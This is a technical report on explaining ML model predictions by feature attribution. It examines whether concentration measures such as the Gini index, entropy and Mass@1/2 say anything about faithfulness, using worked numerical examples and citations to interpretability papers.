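# Attribution concentration curves and whether concentration measures faithfulness

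## What attribution scores are and what faithfulness means

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It takes the model and one input, and scores each feature of that input (a pixel, a word, a column in a medical record) for its contribution to the output. The vector of these scores is the attribution. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

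Methods also differ in how widely they distribute the score. One may put nearly all of it on a few pixels while another spreads it over the whole image. In a minimal example from Sarpong and Commey, a model multiplies two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and receives the input (1, 1), so its output is 1. A Shapley-value calculation that treats an absent feature as zero returns the attribution (1/2, 1/2), because the output is zero unless both features are present. Integrated Gradients, another standard method, returns (0, 1) if it starts from the reference input (1, 0), giving all of the credit to x₂. Both calculations are correct, but they measure slightly different things about the model.

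The attribution (0, 1) is the simpler of the two, and for an image with a million pixels, the simpler attribution would be much easier to read. This report is about whether it is also closer to what the model does. The attribution mass is the sum of the absolute scores, and an attribution is concentrated when a few features account for most of that mass. The Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, can measure this concentration.

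### How the methods arrive at a score

Gradient methods score a feature by ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. This score can understate a feature's importance when the output has saturated. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The output has risen by about 0.993 since x = 0, but the curve has flattened and the gradient is only 0.034, so the feature looks almost irrelevant. SmoothGrad averages the size of the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, which removes much of the speckle from image maps.

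Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′, the baseline, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, and in the saturated example the method recovers the full 0.993. The drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline, as in the earlier two-number model.

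Shapley-value methods come from cooperative game theory. They add the features one at a time, measure how much the output changes when feature i is added, and average that change over every possible order. An exact calculation needs on the order of 2^d model runs for d features, so the popular SHAP tools mostly estimate it. These tools also need a rule for how to represent an absent feature.

Class activation maps apply to image networks. Grad-CAM, the best known, weights each grid of activations in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score, then sums the weighted grids. It sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map is coarse because the grids have a lower resolution than the image.

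Occlusion covers a patch of the input with a reference value and records the drop in output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced a version that repeatedly covers random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. Of all attribution scores, occlusion scores come closest to measuring how the model's output changes when a feature is removed or replaced. Most tests of faithfulness compare attributions with such measured changes.

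### Faithfulness and its neighbours

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately describes how the model reached its prediction. An attribution is faithful to the degree that its scores reflect what drives the output. Faithfulness is a matter of degree because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the explanation and the model will always differ on some inputs, so every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

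Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the more convincing explanations would accompany correct predictions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement, since anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model.

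Concentration misleads most easily when readers mistake plausibility for faithfulness. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, suggest that a map with a narrow focus may be easier for humans to understand. That seems likely, but it is a claim about readers, and it would also hold for a narrow map that highlighted the wrong pixels.

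Localisation is the agreement between an attribution and an object or region that someone has marked in the input. In the pointing game, a common version, a map scores a hit when its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a network may recognise cars partly by the road under them. A faithful map must then highlight road, which counts as an error when the map is compared with the box around the car. A map can also score well by highlighting the object while the model relies on the background.

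Stability is the degree to which similar inputs receive similar attributions. The usual measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution over all inputs within a fixed distance of the original. Jacovi and Goldberg treat instability as evidence against faithfulness, on the assumption that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them. Stability does not establish faithfulness, however, because a method that gave every pixel the same score on every image would be perfectly stable but provide no information about the model.

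### Testing by removal

No one has the true attribution of a deep network to compare against, so most tests change the input and watch the output.

The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues starts with the intact image and sorts its pixels by attribution. It sets the highest-scoring pixels to a constant value, runs the model, and records the probability of the predicted class, then repeats this with the next-highest pixels until all have been replaced. Plotting the probability against the fraction of pixels removed gives the deletion curve. If the top-ranked pixels supported the prediction, the curve drops early and the area under it is small, so a smaller area is better.

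The insertion test instead first gives the model a heavily blurred copy of the image, then restores the pixels in order of attribution, highest first. A good ordering raises the probability quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better.

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use a pair of measures on a rationale, the snippet of text that supposedly supports the prediction. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is cut out:

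comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

where m(x)ⱼ is the probability the model gives to its predicted class j, and r is the rationale. A large drop indicates that the rationale mattered. Sufficiency keeps the rationale and discards everything else; if the probability barely falls, the rationale was enough to carry the prediction. To apply either measure to an attribution, a researcher takes the top k features as the rationale, and so has to choose k.

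Infidelity works differently. Yeh and colleagues proposed it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), and in the notation of Sarpong and Commey, with φ for the attribution, it is

INFD(φ, f, x) = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

The researcher subtracts a random perturbation I from the input x. The product I·φ is the output change predicted from the attribution φ, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

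In the two-number model, how the attributions compare depends on the test. Setting either number to zero drops the output from 1 to 0, whichever goes first, so (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1) have identical deletion curves. Their insertion curves are also identical if insertion starts from (0, 0). Their infidelity scores differ, however. If the perturbation is equally likely to zero x₁, x₂ or both, the true drop is 1 every time. The even split predicts drops of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, for an infidelity of 1/6, which is better than the 1/3 for the concentrated answer, which predicts 0, 1 and 1. But if the perturbation only ever zeroes x₂, which is the comparison behind the answer (0, 1), the concentrated answer does better, with an infidelity of 0 against 1/4 for the even split.

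So infidelity always depends on the choice of perturbation, and sometimes no attribution can bring it to zero. Under the three equally likely perturbations, the best possible scores are (2/3, 2/3), which still leave an infidelity of 1/9 because no sum of separate scores can reproduce a product. Scoring the parts separately assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions behind heat-map explanations, but decline to endorse it.

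### Ranking tests and magnitude tests

Deletion and insertion use the attribution only to order the pixels. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) make this explicit in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* by writing both curves as functions of a ranking, and then train a network to produce rankings that optimize the area under them. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use even less of the attribution, because for a fixed k they depend only on which features are in the top k.

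Gomez and colleagues took one map from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, multiplied all its values by a constant and passed them through a softmax, a function that exaggerates differences while preserving order. Larger constants gave sharper maps, ranging from a broad glow to a small spot, but all of them had exactly the same deletion and insertion areas. A ranking test therefore cannot determine whether the sharp map is more faithful than the broad one.

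Magnitude tests, such as Infidelity, use the size of the scores. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) groups Infidelity with related metrics such as Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of n features and correlates each set's summed scores with the change in output. Gomez and colleagues add a version of deletion that correlates each region's score with the change in class score when that region is removed. They aim to measure calibration, meaning that a region with twice the score of another should have twice the effect. If an attribution met that standard exactly, its shares would equal the shares of measured effect, and its concentration would reflect a property of the model.

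Existing methods are far from calibrated. On a ResNet50 network that classifies bird species, Gomez and colleagues found deletion correlations of 0.57 for RISE and between 0.31 and 0.36 for the other methods they applied to it. The insertion correlations were all slightly negative. They note that these methods were not designed for calibration, so the low figures are perhaps unsurprising.

Tests that use the magnitudes of the scores also differ in how strictly they constrain concentration. A linear correlation doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount. The scores (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) therefore correlate equally well with any set of effects, though the first attribution gives one feature a score of zero and the second is almost flat. Squared-error measures such as infidelity are sensitive to this difference. Completeness constrains only the total, so if the scores must add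 up to 1, both (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1) satisfy it.

Ranking tests are not neutral between sharp and diffuse methods, because real methods differ in their rankings as well as in their spread. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) introduces a method that scores image patches by a statistical measure of dependence, and varies the fineness of the patch grid on 1,000 ImageNet images. Coarser grids, which give more diffuse maps, improved the insertion score, while sharper maps had better deletion scores. The paper's explanation is that insertion starts from an almost empty image, where a diffuse map adds useful secondary evidence sooner. A method can therefore look more or less faithful depending on which of the two scores a researcher reports.

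### The trouble with removing things

All of these tests share a weakness. An image with its most important pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the model's training data, so if the output falls, the cause may be the missing evidence, or the model may be behaving erratically on an unfamiliar input.

Petsiuk and colleagues recognized when they designed the tests that altering an image can itself mislead the classifier. For example, if an oval patch of pixels is restored to a plain canvas, the classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges that could be mistaken for shapes. For deletion they replaced pixels with constant values, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Gomez and colleagues checked how much altered images differ from normal ones by plotting the network's internal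 representations of them beside those of 500 unaltered test images. With 40% of the image masked, its representation was already well away from those of the unaltered images. Blurring also moved the representations away, though apparently less far.

The obvious remedy is retraining, which means removing the features from all the data, training a new model, and measuring how much accuracy falls. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) point out in *Don't be fooled* that the new model can learn to infer the label from which features are missing, which inflates the score of any attribution method whose masks encode the label. They instead train one substitute model on randomly masked inputs and use it to evaluate every method. This avoids the leak and takes far less computation, but it tests the substitute, which only approximates the model that made the prediction.

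### Two views of concentration

On one view, concentration is a sign of a good explanation. If a model relies on a few features, a faithful attribution must concentrate its scores on them, and small scores spread over the other features are probably noise. Some methods favor concentrated attributions by design. Fong and Vedaldi's "meaningful perturbations" method, which Sarpong and Commey describe, searches for a mask that suppresses the prediction as much as possible, with a penalty on the mask's size.

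The rival view is that concentration describes only the shape of an attribution. Gomez and colleagues treat it this way in practice. Their sparsity measure divides the highest score in the map by the mean score and doesn't use the model's output. They intend it to measure a separate property from the faithfulness tests, alongside them. A model may draw on hundreds of weak cues, in which case a concentrated attribution leaves most of them out.

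Their softmax exercise already rules out the strongest form of the first view, that concentration guarantees faithfulness, because anyone can make a map as concentrated as they like without running the model again. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that, among the attributions real methods produce, the concentrated ones tend to be more faithful. Testing that claim requires measuring concentration and faithfulness separately on the same predictions, with a faithfulness test that is sensitive to differences in concentration.

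## How a concentration curve is drawn and summarised

Concentration is the easier of the two properties to measure, because the calculation uses only the attribution and never runs the model. Suppose two methods score the same five features of one input. Call the scores (8, 1, 1, 0, 0) the focused attribution and the scores (3, 3, 2, 1, 1) the spread attribution. Both have an attribution mass of 10. Drawing their concentration curves takes four steps before any plotting:

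1. Take the absolute value of every score, so that strong evidence against the prediction counts as much as strong evidence for it.
2. Sort the absolute scores from largest to smallest.
3. Add them up one at a time and keep the running totals.
4. Divide every running total by the attribution mass.

The running totals for the focused attribution are 8, 9, 10, 10 and 10. Division by 10 turns them into shares:

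| Features counted | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused (8, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread (3, 3, 2, 1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

The curve plots these shares against the fraction of features counted. It starts at (0, 0), and straight lines join the points. If every feature had the same score, the curve would be the diagonal of the square. Any other attribution gives a curve above the diagonal, steeper at first and then flatter, because each feature adds no more than the one before it.

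*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) plots this curve for several attribution methods on a video classifier. Its features are small cells of space and time within a clip, and it averages the curve over 120 clips. A curve further to the left means fewer cells hold the attribution mass.

Economists draw the same information the other way round. The Lorenz curve sorts people from poorest to richest and plots the share of wealth that the poorest fraction holds. For the focused attribution it passes through 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The top k features hold whatever the bottom d − k do not, so if C is the concentration curve and L the Lorenz curve,

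C(k/d) = 1 − L(1 − k/d)

Rotating one curve by 180 degrees about the centre of the square therefore gives the other, so the area between each curve and the diagonal is the same.

### The Gini index

The Gini index is twice that area. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give a formula that needs no drawing. Write a₍ₖ₎ for the k-th smallest absolute score and A for the attribution mass. Then

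G = 1 − 2 × Σₖ (a₍ₖ₎ / A) × (d − k + ½) / d

Each share gets a weight based on its rank. With five features, the weights run from 0.9 for the smallest share down to 0.1 for the largest. The Gini index is one minus twice the weighted sum of the shares. The focused attribution has a weighted sum of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16, so its Gini index is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. The spread attribution has a weighted sum of 0.38 and a Gini index of 0.24.

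Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) adopted this formula for attributions in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, and later software cites them for it. Their supplement also describes the index as 0.5 minus the area under the Lorenz curve, which is half the value the formula gives. Anyone recomputing their values should use the formula.

The documentation of Xplique, a software library of explanation methods, prints an expression that looks different. In the notation above, Xplique's *Sparseness* is

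G = 2 × Σₖ k × a₍ₖ₎ / (d × A) − (d + 1) / d

The two expressions are equal. The weight (d − k + ½)/d in Hurley and Rickard's formula is (d + ½)/d minus k/d. Because the shares sum to 1, the first term and the formula's leading 1 combine to give 1 − 2(d + ½)/d, which is −(d + 1)/d. The second term contributes 2/d times the sum of k × a₍ₖ₎/A, which is the other term in Xplique's version. For the focused attribution, Σ k × a₍ₖ₎ = 3 + 4 + 40 = 47, so Xplique's version gives 94/50 − 6/5, which is again 0.68.

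Xplique's form of the index implies that G falls by 2δj/d when a share δ of the mass moves down j ranks without changing the order. For a given δ, the drop depends only on the distance in ranks. In a large image, moving a tenth of the mass from the top pixel to the tenth-ranked pixel hardly changes the index, while moving it to a pixel in the middle of the ranking lowers the index by about 0.1.

### Entropy, half the mass and the top few

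*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) introduced a measure that starts from the same shares. It divides each absolute score by the attribution mass to get pᵢ, the feature's fractional contribution, and defines the complexity of the attribution as the Shannon entropy of these fractions:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Features with a zero score add nothing to the entropy. The entropy is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and ln d when all the scores are equal. It is 0.64 for the focused attribution and 1.50 for the spread one. Dividing by ln 5, which is 1.61, gives normalised entropies of about 0.40 and 0.93. The exponential of the entropy, which is perhaps easier to picture, is the number of equally scored features that would have the same entropy. That number is 1.9 for the focused attribution and 4.5 for the spread one.

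The paper treats this as a measure of how hard an explanation is to understand, and states that an attribution with equal scores would be complex even if it were faithful. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of such definitions, calls the entropy definition computationally convenient but cautions that it may not match how people think of complexity.

Published entropies are not always on the same scale. According to BEExAI's *Metrics*, the benchmark library standardises the entropy by the number of features, d, to bring it between 0 and 1. Dividing by either ln d or d would do this, but dividing by ln d gives 0.40 and 0.93 for the two examples, while dividing by d gives 0.13 and 0.30.

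Two other summaries are single points on the curve. Mass@1/2, which Trędowicz and colleagues report, is the smallest fraction of features that together hold half of the attribution mass, so lower values mean more concentration. It is 0.2 for the focused attribution, which needs one of its five features to reach half, and 0.4 for the spread attribution, which needs two.

The top-m share instead fixes the number of features and measures their combined share. With m = 2, it is 0.9 for the focused attribution and 0.6 for the spread one. Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura (2019), in *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions*, divide this share by m to get the mean importance of the top m features. That mean lies between 1/d, when all features have equal scores, and 1/m, when the top m hold everything. They prefer high values because equal scores would not help anyone decide which features matter.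 That is a reason to want an informative explanation, but if a model does use its features equally, a faithful explanation would give them equal scores.

Random scores also produce a curve above the diagonal, so such a curve is not necessarily a sign of structure. Trędowicz and colleagues include a random control, and its Mass@1/2 is 0.293 on all three of their datasets, compared with 0.5 for equal scores. Scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 should give this value, because the top fraction u of them holds 1 − (1 − u)² of the mass, which reaches one half at u = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293. With many features, the Gini index of uniform random scores is 1/3, and that of the absolute values of Gaussian noise is about 0.41. The spread attribution has a Gini index of 0.24, so it is flatter than either.

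### What one number loses

Two attributions can have the same Gini index and differently shaped curves. Compare a spike on a low plateau, (6, 1, 1, 1, 1), with an even ramp, (4, 3, 2, 1, 0):

| | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | All 5 | Gini | Normalised entropy | Mass@1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| Ramp | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.4 |

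The curves cross at two features, so which one is more concentrated depends on what the reader needs. The spike is more concentrated for someone who wants the single most important feature, since its top feature holds 60% of the mass, compared with 40% for the ramp. If the goal is a short list that covers 90% of the mass, the ramp is more concentrated because it needs only three features, one fewer than the spike. Both have the same Gini index, because it depends on the total area under the curve and the differences on either side of the crossing cancel exactly.

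Changing the ramp slightly, to (4.1, 3, 2, 0.9, 0), makes the measures contradict each other. Its Gini index rises to 0.41, so it now counts as more concentrated than the spike, but its normalised entropy is 0.79, still above the spike's 0.76, which indicates less concentration. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found that concentration measures also disagree on ImageNet maps.

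The Gini index also loses detail on large images. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 features. If one pixel holds all the mass, the index is 0.99998. If 100 pixels share it equally, the index is 0.998, and if 1,000 share it, 0.980. A reader would see a single dot and a patch of 1,000 pixels as very different explanations, but their Gini values differ by only 0.02. Normalised entropy separates the three cases better, with values of 0 for one pixel, 0.43 for 100 and 0.64 for 1,000. In pixel-level maps, a small difference in Gini may therefore mean a large difference in how much of the image a person has to inspect, so it helps to look at the left-hand end of the curve as well.

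### Six criteria for a measure of sparsity

Hurley and Rickard set out six criteria for judging which measures of sparsity behave as they should. Four come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality, and the other two come from later work on signals. Because of Dalton's influence, the criteria are described in terms of wealth, with a score taking the place of a person's wealth. The examples below all start from the scores (0, 1, 3, 5), which have a Gini index of 0.47 and which Hurley and Rickard use for most of their tests.

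| Criterion | Change to the attribution | Required effect on concentration | New scores | New Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some score from a higher-scoring feature to a lower-scoring one, by less than half the gap | Falls | (0, 2, 3, 4) | 0.36 |
| Scaling | Multiply every score by the same positive number | None | (0, 2, 6, 10) | 0.47 |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to every absolute score | Falls | (1, 2, 4, 6) | 0.33 |
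| Cloning | Duplicate every feature along with its score | None | (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5) | 0.47 |
| Bill Gates | Keep raising one feature's score after it has become large enough | Rises | (0, 1, 3, 20) | 0.65 |
| Babies | Add a feature with a score of zero | Rises | (0, 0, 1, 3, 5) | 0.58 |

The Robin Hood criterion is the central one on the list. When two curves for the same number of features do not cross, transfers of this kind can turn the higher curve into the lower one. Every measure that meets the criterion must then rank the two attributions the same way, so measures like the Gini index and entropy can disagree only when the curves cross. Some familiar measures, such as the sum of absolute scores and the count of zeros, fail the criterion because the transfer in the table leaves them unchanged, at 9 and 1 respectively.

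Scaling lets a researcher compare methods that report scores in different units, which a count of scores above a fixed threshold does not allow. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) use the Gini index alongside such a count, the share of a text's tokens whose absolute score is at least 0.1. If a method reported every score ten times larger, that share could change completely while the explanation stayed the same.

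Rising Tide covers a faint haze over the whole image. It also distinguishes the scores (0, 1, 2), which have a Gini index of 0.44, from (10, 11, 12), which have a Gini index of 0.04. A linear correlation cannot distinguish these two sets of scores.

Hurley and Rickard checked fifteen measures against the six criteria and gave a proof or counterexample for each result. Only the Gini index met all six. The Hoyer measure, which compares the sum of the scores with the square root of the sum of their squares, came second, failing only Cloning. Counting zeros met two criteria, Scaling and Babies. They consider the count unsuitable for most practical purposes because it treats a tiny score like a large one and breaks down when there is noise. The objection applies fairly strongly to gradient-based attributions, which rarely contain exact zeros.

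Some of the six criteria follow from others. Hurley and Rickard prove that Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates, and that these two with Cloning imply Babies. The second proof starts with N + 1 copies of a set of N scores. Emptying one copy and distributing its scores over those in the other copies, in proportion to their size, raises concentration because the transfers run from low scores to high ones. Rescaling then gives N copies of the original scores and N zeros, one for each copy. By Cloning, this is as concentrated as a single copy with one zero, so adding a zero to the original scores raises concentration.

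The verdict on the Gini index therefore depends a good deal on Cloning, which Hurley and Rickard call "somewhat controversial". They argue for it on the grounds that measured sparsity should stabilise as more values are drawn from a distribution. In their test with a Poisson distribution, only the Gini index, the Hoyer measure and kurtosis did so. They add that when the number of features is fixed, the Gini index and the Hoyer measure both satisfy all the required criteria.

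The entropies among the fifteen measures do poorly, but Hurley and Rickard compute them from squared or unnormalised values, so these results do not apply to entropy complexity. Normalised entropy, computed from the shares, meets every criterion except Cloning. If each feature of the focused attribution splits into two identical ones, the Gini index stays at 0.68 but the normalised entropy rises from 0.40 to 0.58.

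Which behaviour is better depends on the purpose. Ten highlighted words out of 100 and 100 highlighted words out of 1,000 have the same Gini index, 0.9, if the highlighted words share the mass equally. The explanations are equally selective as a proportion of the text, but a person has ten times as many words to read in the longer one, which the unnormalised entropy reflects. Neither measure uses the model, and none of the six criteria requires it to, so meeting all six qualifies the Gini index only as a measure of inequality. The criteria also assume that the order of the features is irrelevant, which is natural for incomes but more debatable for the pixels of an image.

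### Choices that move the result

A published Gini value is the end of a chain of processing steps, and papers differ in almost all of them.

The first step in drawing the curve is to handle negative scores. Chalasani and colleagues and Xplique take absolute values, while Grad-CAM maps are already clipped at zero. For the scores (4, −4, 1, 1, 0), the Gini index is 0.44 with absolute values and 0.60 after clipping, because clipping sets one of the two entries largest in magnitude to zero. A comparison between Grad-CAM and a method with signed scores may therefore partly reflect how negative scores were handled.

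*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) departs further from the standard recipe. It scores the words in a language model's vocabulary for their link to one internal feature of the model, and computes the top-k share as a fraction of the positive mass only. It computes the Gini index from the top k scores alone. With k = 3, this would give the focused attribution a Gini index of 0.47 instead of 0.68, because it drops the two zeros that made the distribution so unequal. The paper also applies a softmax to the scores before computing entropy, so doubling every score changes the entropy, which violates Scaling.

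Colour images have three scores per pixel, one for each channel. *FRInGe* (2026) computes the Gini index over all 3 × height × width absolute entries, and reports it only as a descriptive statistic alongside its faithfulness tests. Xplique averages the channels first. Signed scores can cancel when averaged. Suppose one pixel has channel scores (3, −3, 0) and another has (1, 1, 1). Kept separate, the six absolute entries have a Gini index of 0.39. If averaging comes before the absolute value, the pixels score 0 and 1, and the index is 0.50, the highest possible with two features. If the absolute value comes first, they score 2 and 1, and the index is 0.17. The order of these two steps also changes which pixel scores higher.

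Grouping pixels into equal-sized patches and averaging the scores in each patch never raises the Gini index of non-negative scores. The averaging is a set of Robin Hood transfers, which cannot raise the index, and merging the identical pixels is Cloning in reverse, which leaves it unchanged. How far the index falls depends on where the high scores lie. For example, the pixel rows (4, 4, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 4, 0) both have a Gini index of 0.5. Averaging adjacent pairs turns the first into (4, 0), which still has an index of 0.5, and the second into (2, 2), which has an index of 0. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) found a difference of this kind between real models when it measured the Gini index of attribution maps at several spatial scales. The index stayed relatively stable for the standard image model CLIP and changed more for versions trained to resist adversarial changes to the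 input. The gap between two models' Gini indices can therefore widen or narrow with patch size.

Enlarging a coarse map can change its Gini index, depending on the method. Copying each cell into a block of identical pixels is pure Cloning and leaves the index unchanged, but smooth interpolation adds intermediate values that can change it. For example, enlarging (4, 0) to four cells gives (4, 4, 0, 0) by copying, with a Gini index of 0.50, and (4, 3, 1, 0) by linear interpolation, with an index of 0.44. For a class activation map, it is safer to measure concentration on the original grid, or at least to name the interpolation method.

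Padding matters most for text, where software often fills short inputs up to a common length. If the filler tokens receive zero scores, the Babies criterion guarantees that the Gini index rises. Adding m zeros to d features gives a new index G′ with

1 − G′ = (1 − G) × d / (d + m)

Adding seven padding tokens would raise the spread attribution's score from 0.24 to 0.683, just above the focused attribution's score without padding, even though the explanation of the five real tokens would not change.

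Zeros in the input data can raise an attribution's Gini index. Chalasani and colleagues point out that most of the area in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, is black, and that their Mushroom dataset becomes sparse when they expand its 22 categorical features into 120 yes-or-no columns. At most 22 of these columns are active for any one mushroom, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the inactive ones a score of zero. An attribution spread equally across 22 active columns would have a Gini index of 1 − 22/120, or about 0.82. If the columns of each categorical feature were added back together, the same attribution would have an index of 0. Chalasani and colleagues therefore report the change in Gini from one model to another on the same data. This is a sensible precaution, and any comparison across datasets would need it too.

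The index is calculated for each input and then averaged over the test set. One can instead average the absolute scores first and calculate a single index from the averages, but this measures concentration across the whole dataset rather than within each input. Suppose the scores for five inputs are the focused attribution shifted one place each time, wrapping around at the end: (8, 1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 8, 1, 1, 0) and so on. Each input has a Gini index of 0.68, so the mean is 0.68. The averaged scores are (2, 2, 2, 2, 2), which have an index of 0, because attribution is concentrated on a few features for each input but spread evenly over all five features across the dataset. When every input has the same total attribution, the index of the averaged scores cannot exceed the mean of the separate indices.

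Averaging the curves is safer for the Gini index, since the area under an average curve is the average of the areas. It does not work for Mass@1/2, because the point where the average curve crosses one half is generally not the average of the individual curves' crossing points. It is better to compute Mass@1/2 for each clip and then average the results, as Trędowicz and colleagues do.

### The ceiling for short inputs

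The Gini index of d feature scores has a maximum of 1 − 1/d, reached when only one score is non-zero. The index is often described as running from 0 to 1, and Chalasani and colleagues state that a single non-zero score gives exactly 1. The BEExAI documentation repeats this, although both sources use a formula that gives 1 − 1/d. The difference is negligible for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, where the maximum is 0.9987, but with five features the maximum is 0.8.

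The maximum Gini index depends on the length of the text, and sentences are short enough for this to matter. One example input in the study by Dhaini and colleagues, "She takes her to a hospital", has six words, so no word-level attribution for it can score above about 0.83. A four-word sentence with all its mass on one word has a Gini index of 0.75, the same as a forty-word paragraph with its mass spread equally over ten words. The study's GECO and Stereotypes datasets pair each sentence with a version that differs only in its gendered words, so both versions have the same maximum if they have the same number of tokens. Texts of different lengths have different maximums, which affects comparisons between them.

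Multiplying the index by d/(d − 1) makes its maximum 1 for every length. The focused attribution then scores 0.85. However, the rescaled index no longer satisfies Cloning, since duplicating every feature lowers the score to 0.76. The correction suits sentences, where each word is a natural unit. It makes less sense for images, because the number of pixels depends partly on an arbitrary resolution, and it would barely change the result there anyway.

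### The curve as a cut-off rule

The curve can also be used to shorten an attribution. If we follow it until it reaches a chosen share of the mass, say 80%, the features counted so far are the smallest set that holds that share. At 80%, this set has one feature for the focused attribution and three for the spread one. At 95%, the sets have three and five features. Mass@1/2 is the size of the set at 50%, expressed as a fraction of all features.

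*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) reports both the Gini index and the number of features needed to reach 80% of the attribution mass. For a model of log prices in a dataset called Mobile, three attribution methods have Gini indices of 0.616, 0.556 and 0.531, but each needs three features to reach 80%. Because the count takes only whole values, it can stay the same when the index differs. The deletion test cannot separate the methods either, because they rank the features identically.

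Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) prunes its attribution graphs with the same kind of rule. These graphs describe how a language model computes its answer to a prompt. The method replaces parts of the model with a component that is easier to interpret, then traces the computational steps from input to output. The graphs soon have too many nodes to read. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* generates its graphs with Anthropic's open-source library and selects nodes by a "Cumulative Influence Threshold". In terms of the curve, this amounts to ranking the nodes by influence and keeping them from the top until their running share reaches the threshold. The pruned graph is therefore smaller when a few nodes hold most of the influence than when many share it.

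A chosen share of 80% means 80% of the total attribution mass. The model may not keep 80% of its output if it sees only the selected features. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes a definition by Nguyen and Martínez, called effective complexity, that bases the cut-off on the model's performance instead. It is the smallest number of important features needed to keep the expected loss in performance within a set tolerance. Computing it requires many runs of the model, whereas computing the share of the mass requires none.

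The choice of cut-off can also affect a test of faithfulness such as comprehensiveness, which removes the top features. If the rule is "remove the features that hold 80% of the mass", the test removes three features for the spread attribution and one for the focused attribution. Removing more of the input will usually cause a larger drop, so the spread attribution has an advantage unrelated to its accuracy. A threshold on the individual scores can have the opposite effect. Dhaini and colleagues remove tokens whose scores exceed a threshold, which they vary from 0.1 to 1. Twenty tokens with scores of 0.05 each would fall below the lowest setting, so the test would remove nothing. Removing the same number of features for every method avoids both effects.

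## What the mathematics says about concentration and faithfulness

The concentration of an attribution constrains its faithfulness very little, as two small constructions show. Shuffling the scores among the features doesn't change their concentration but can make them unfaithful. If we instead square the scores, they become more concentrated, but the result of every test that uses only their ranking stays the same. Proofs and worked examples below without a cited source are original and short enough to check by hand.

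### Shuffling and squaring

Suppose a model adds up separate contributions from five features, and removing the features one at a time lowers its output by 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8. The attribution (0, 0, 1, 1, 8) matches these measured effects exactly. Reversing the scores to (8, 1, 1, 0, 0) gives the highest score to a feature with no effect and zero to the feature that contributes 80% of the output. The correlation between the reversed attribution and the effects is −0.41. Both attributions have a Gini index of 0.68 and the same concentration curve, entropy and Mass@1/2, because none of these depends on which feature has which score.

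Other sparsity measures have the same limitation. Hurley and Rickard set basic conditions, separate from their six criteria, that require every sparsity measure to ignore the order and signs of the scores. These five scores have 30 distinct arrangements, all with the same Gini index, but only one is correct. The attribution (0, 0, 1, 1, −8) also has an index of 0.68, even though it counts the decisive feature as evidence against the prediction.

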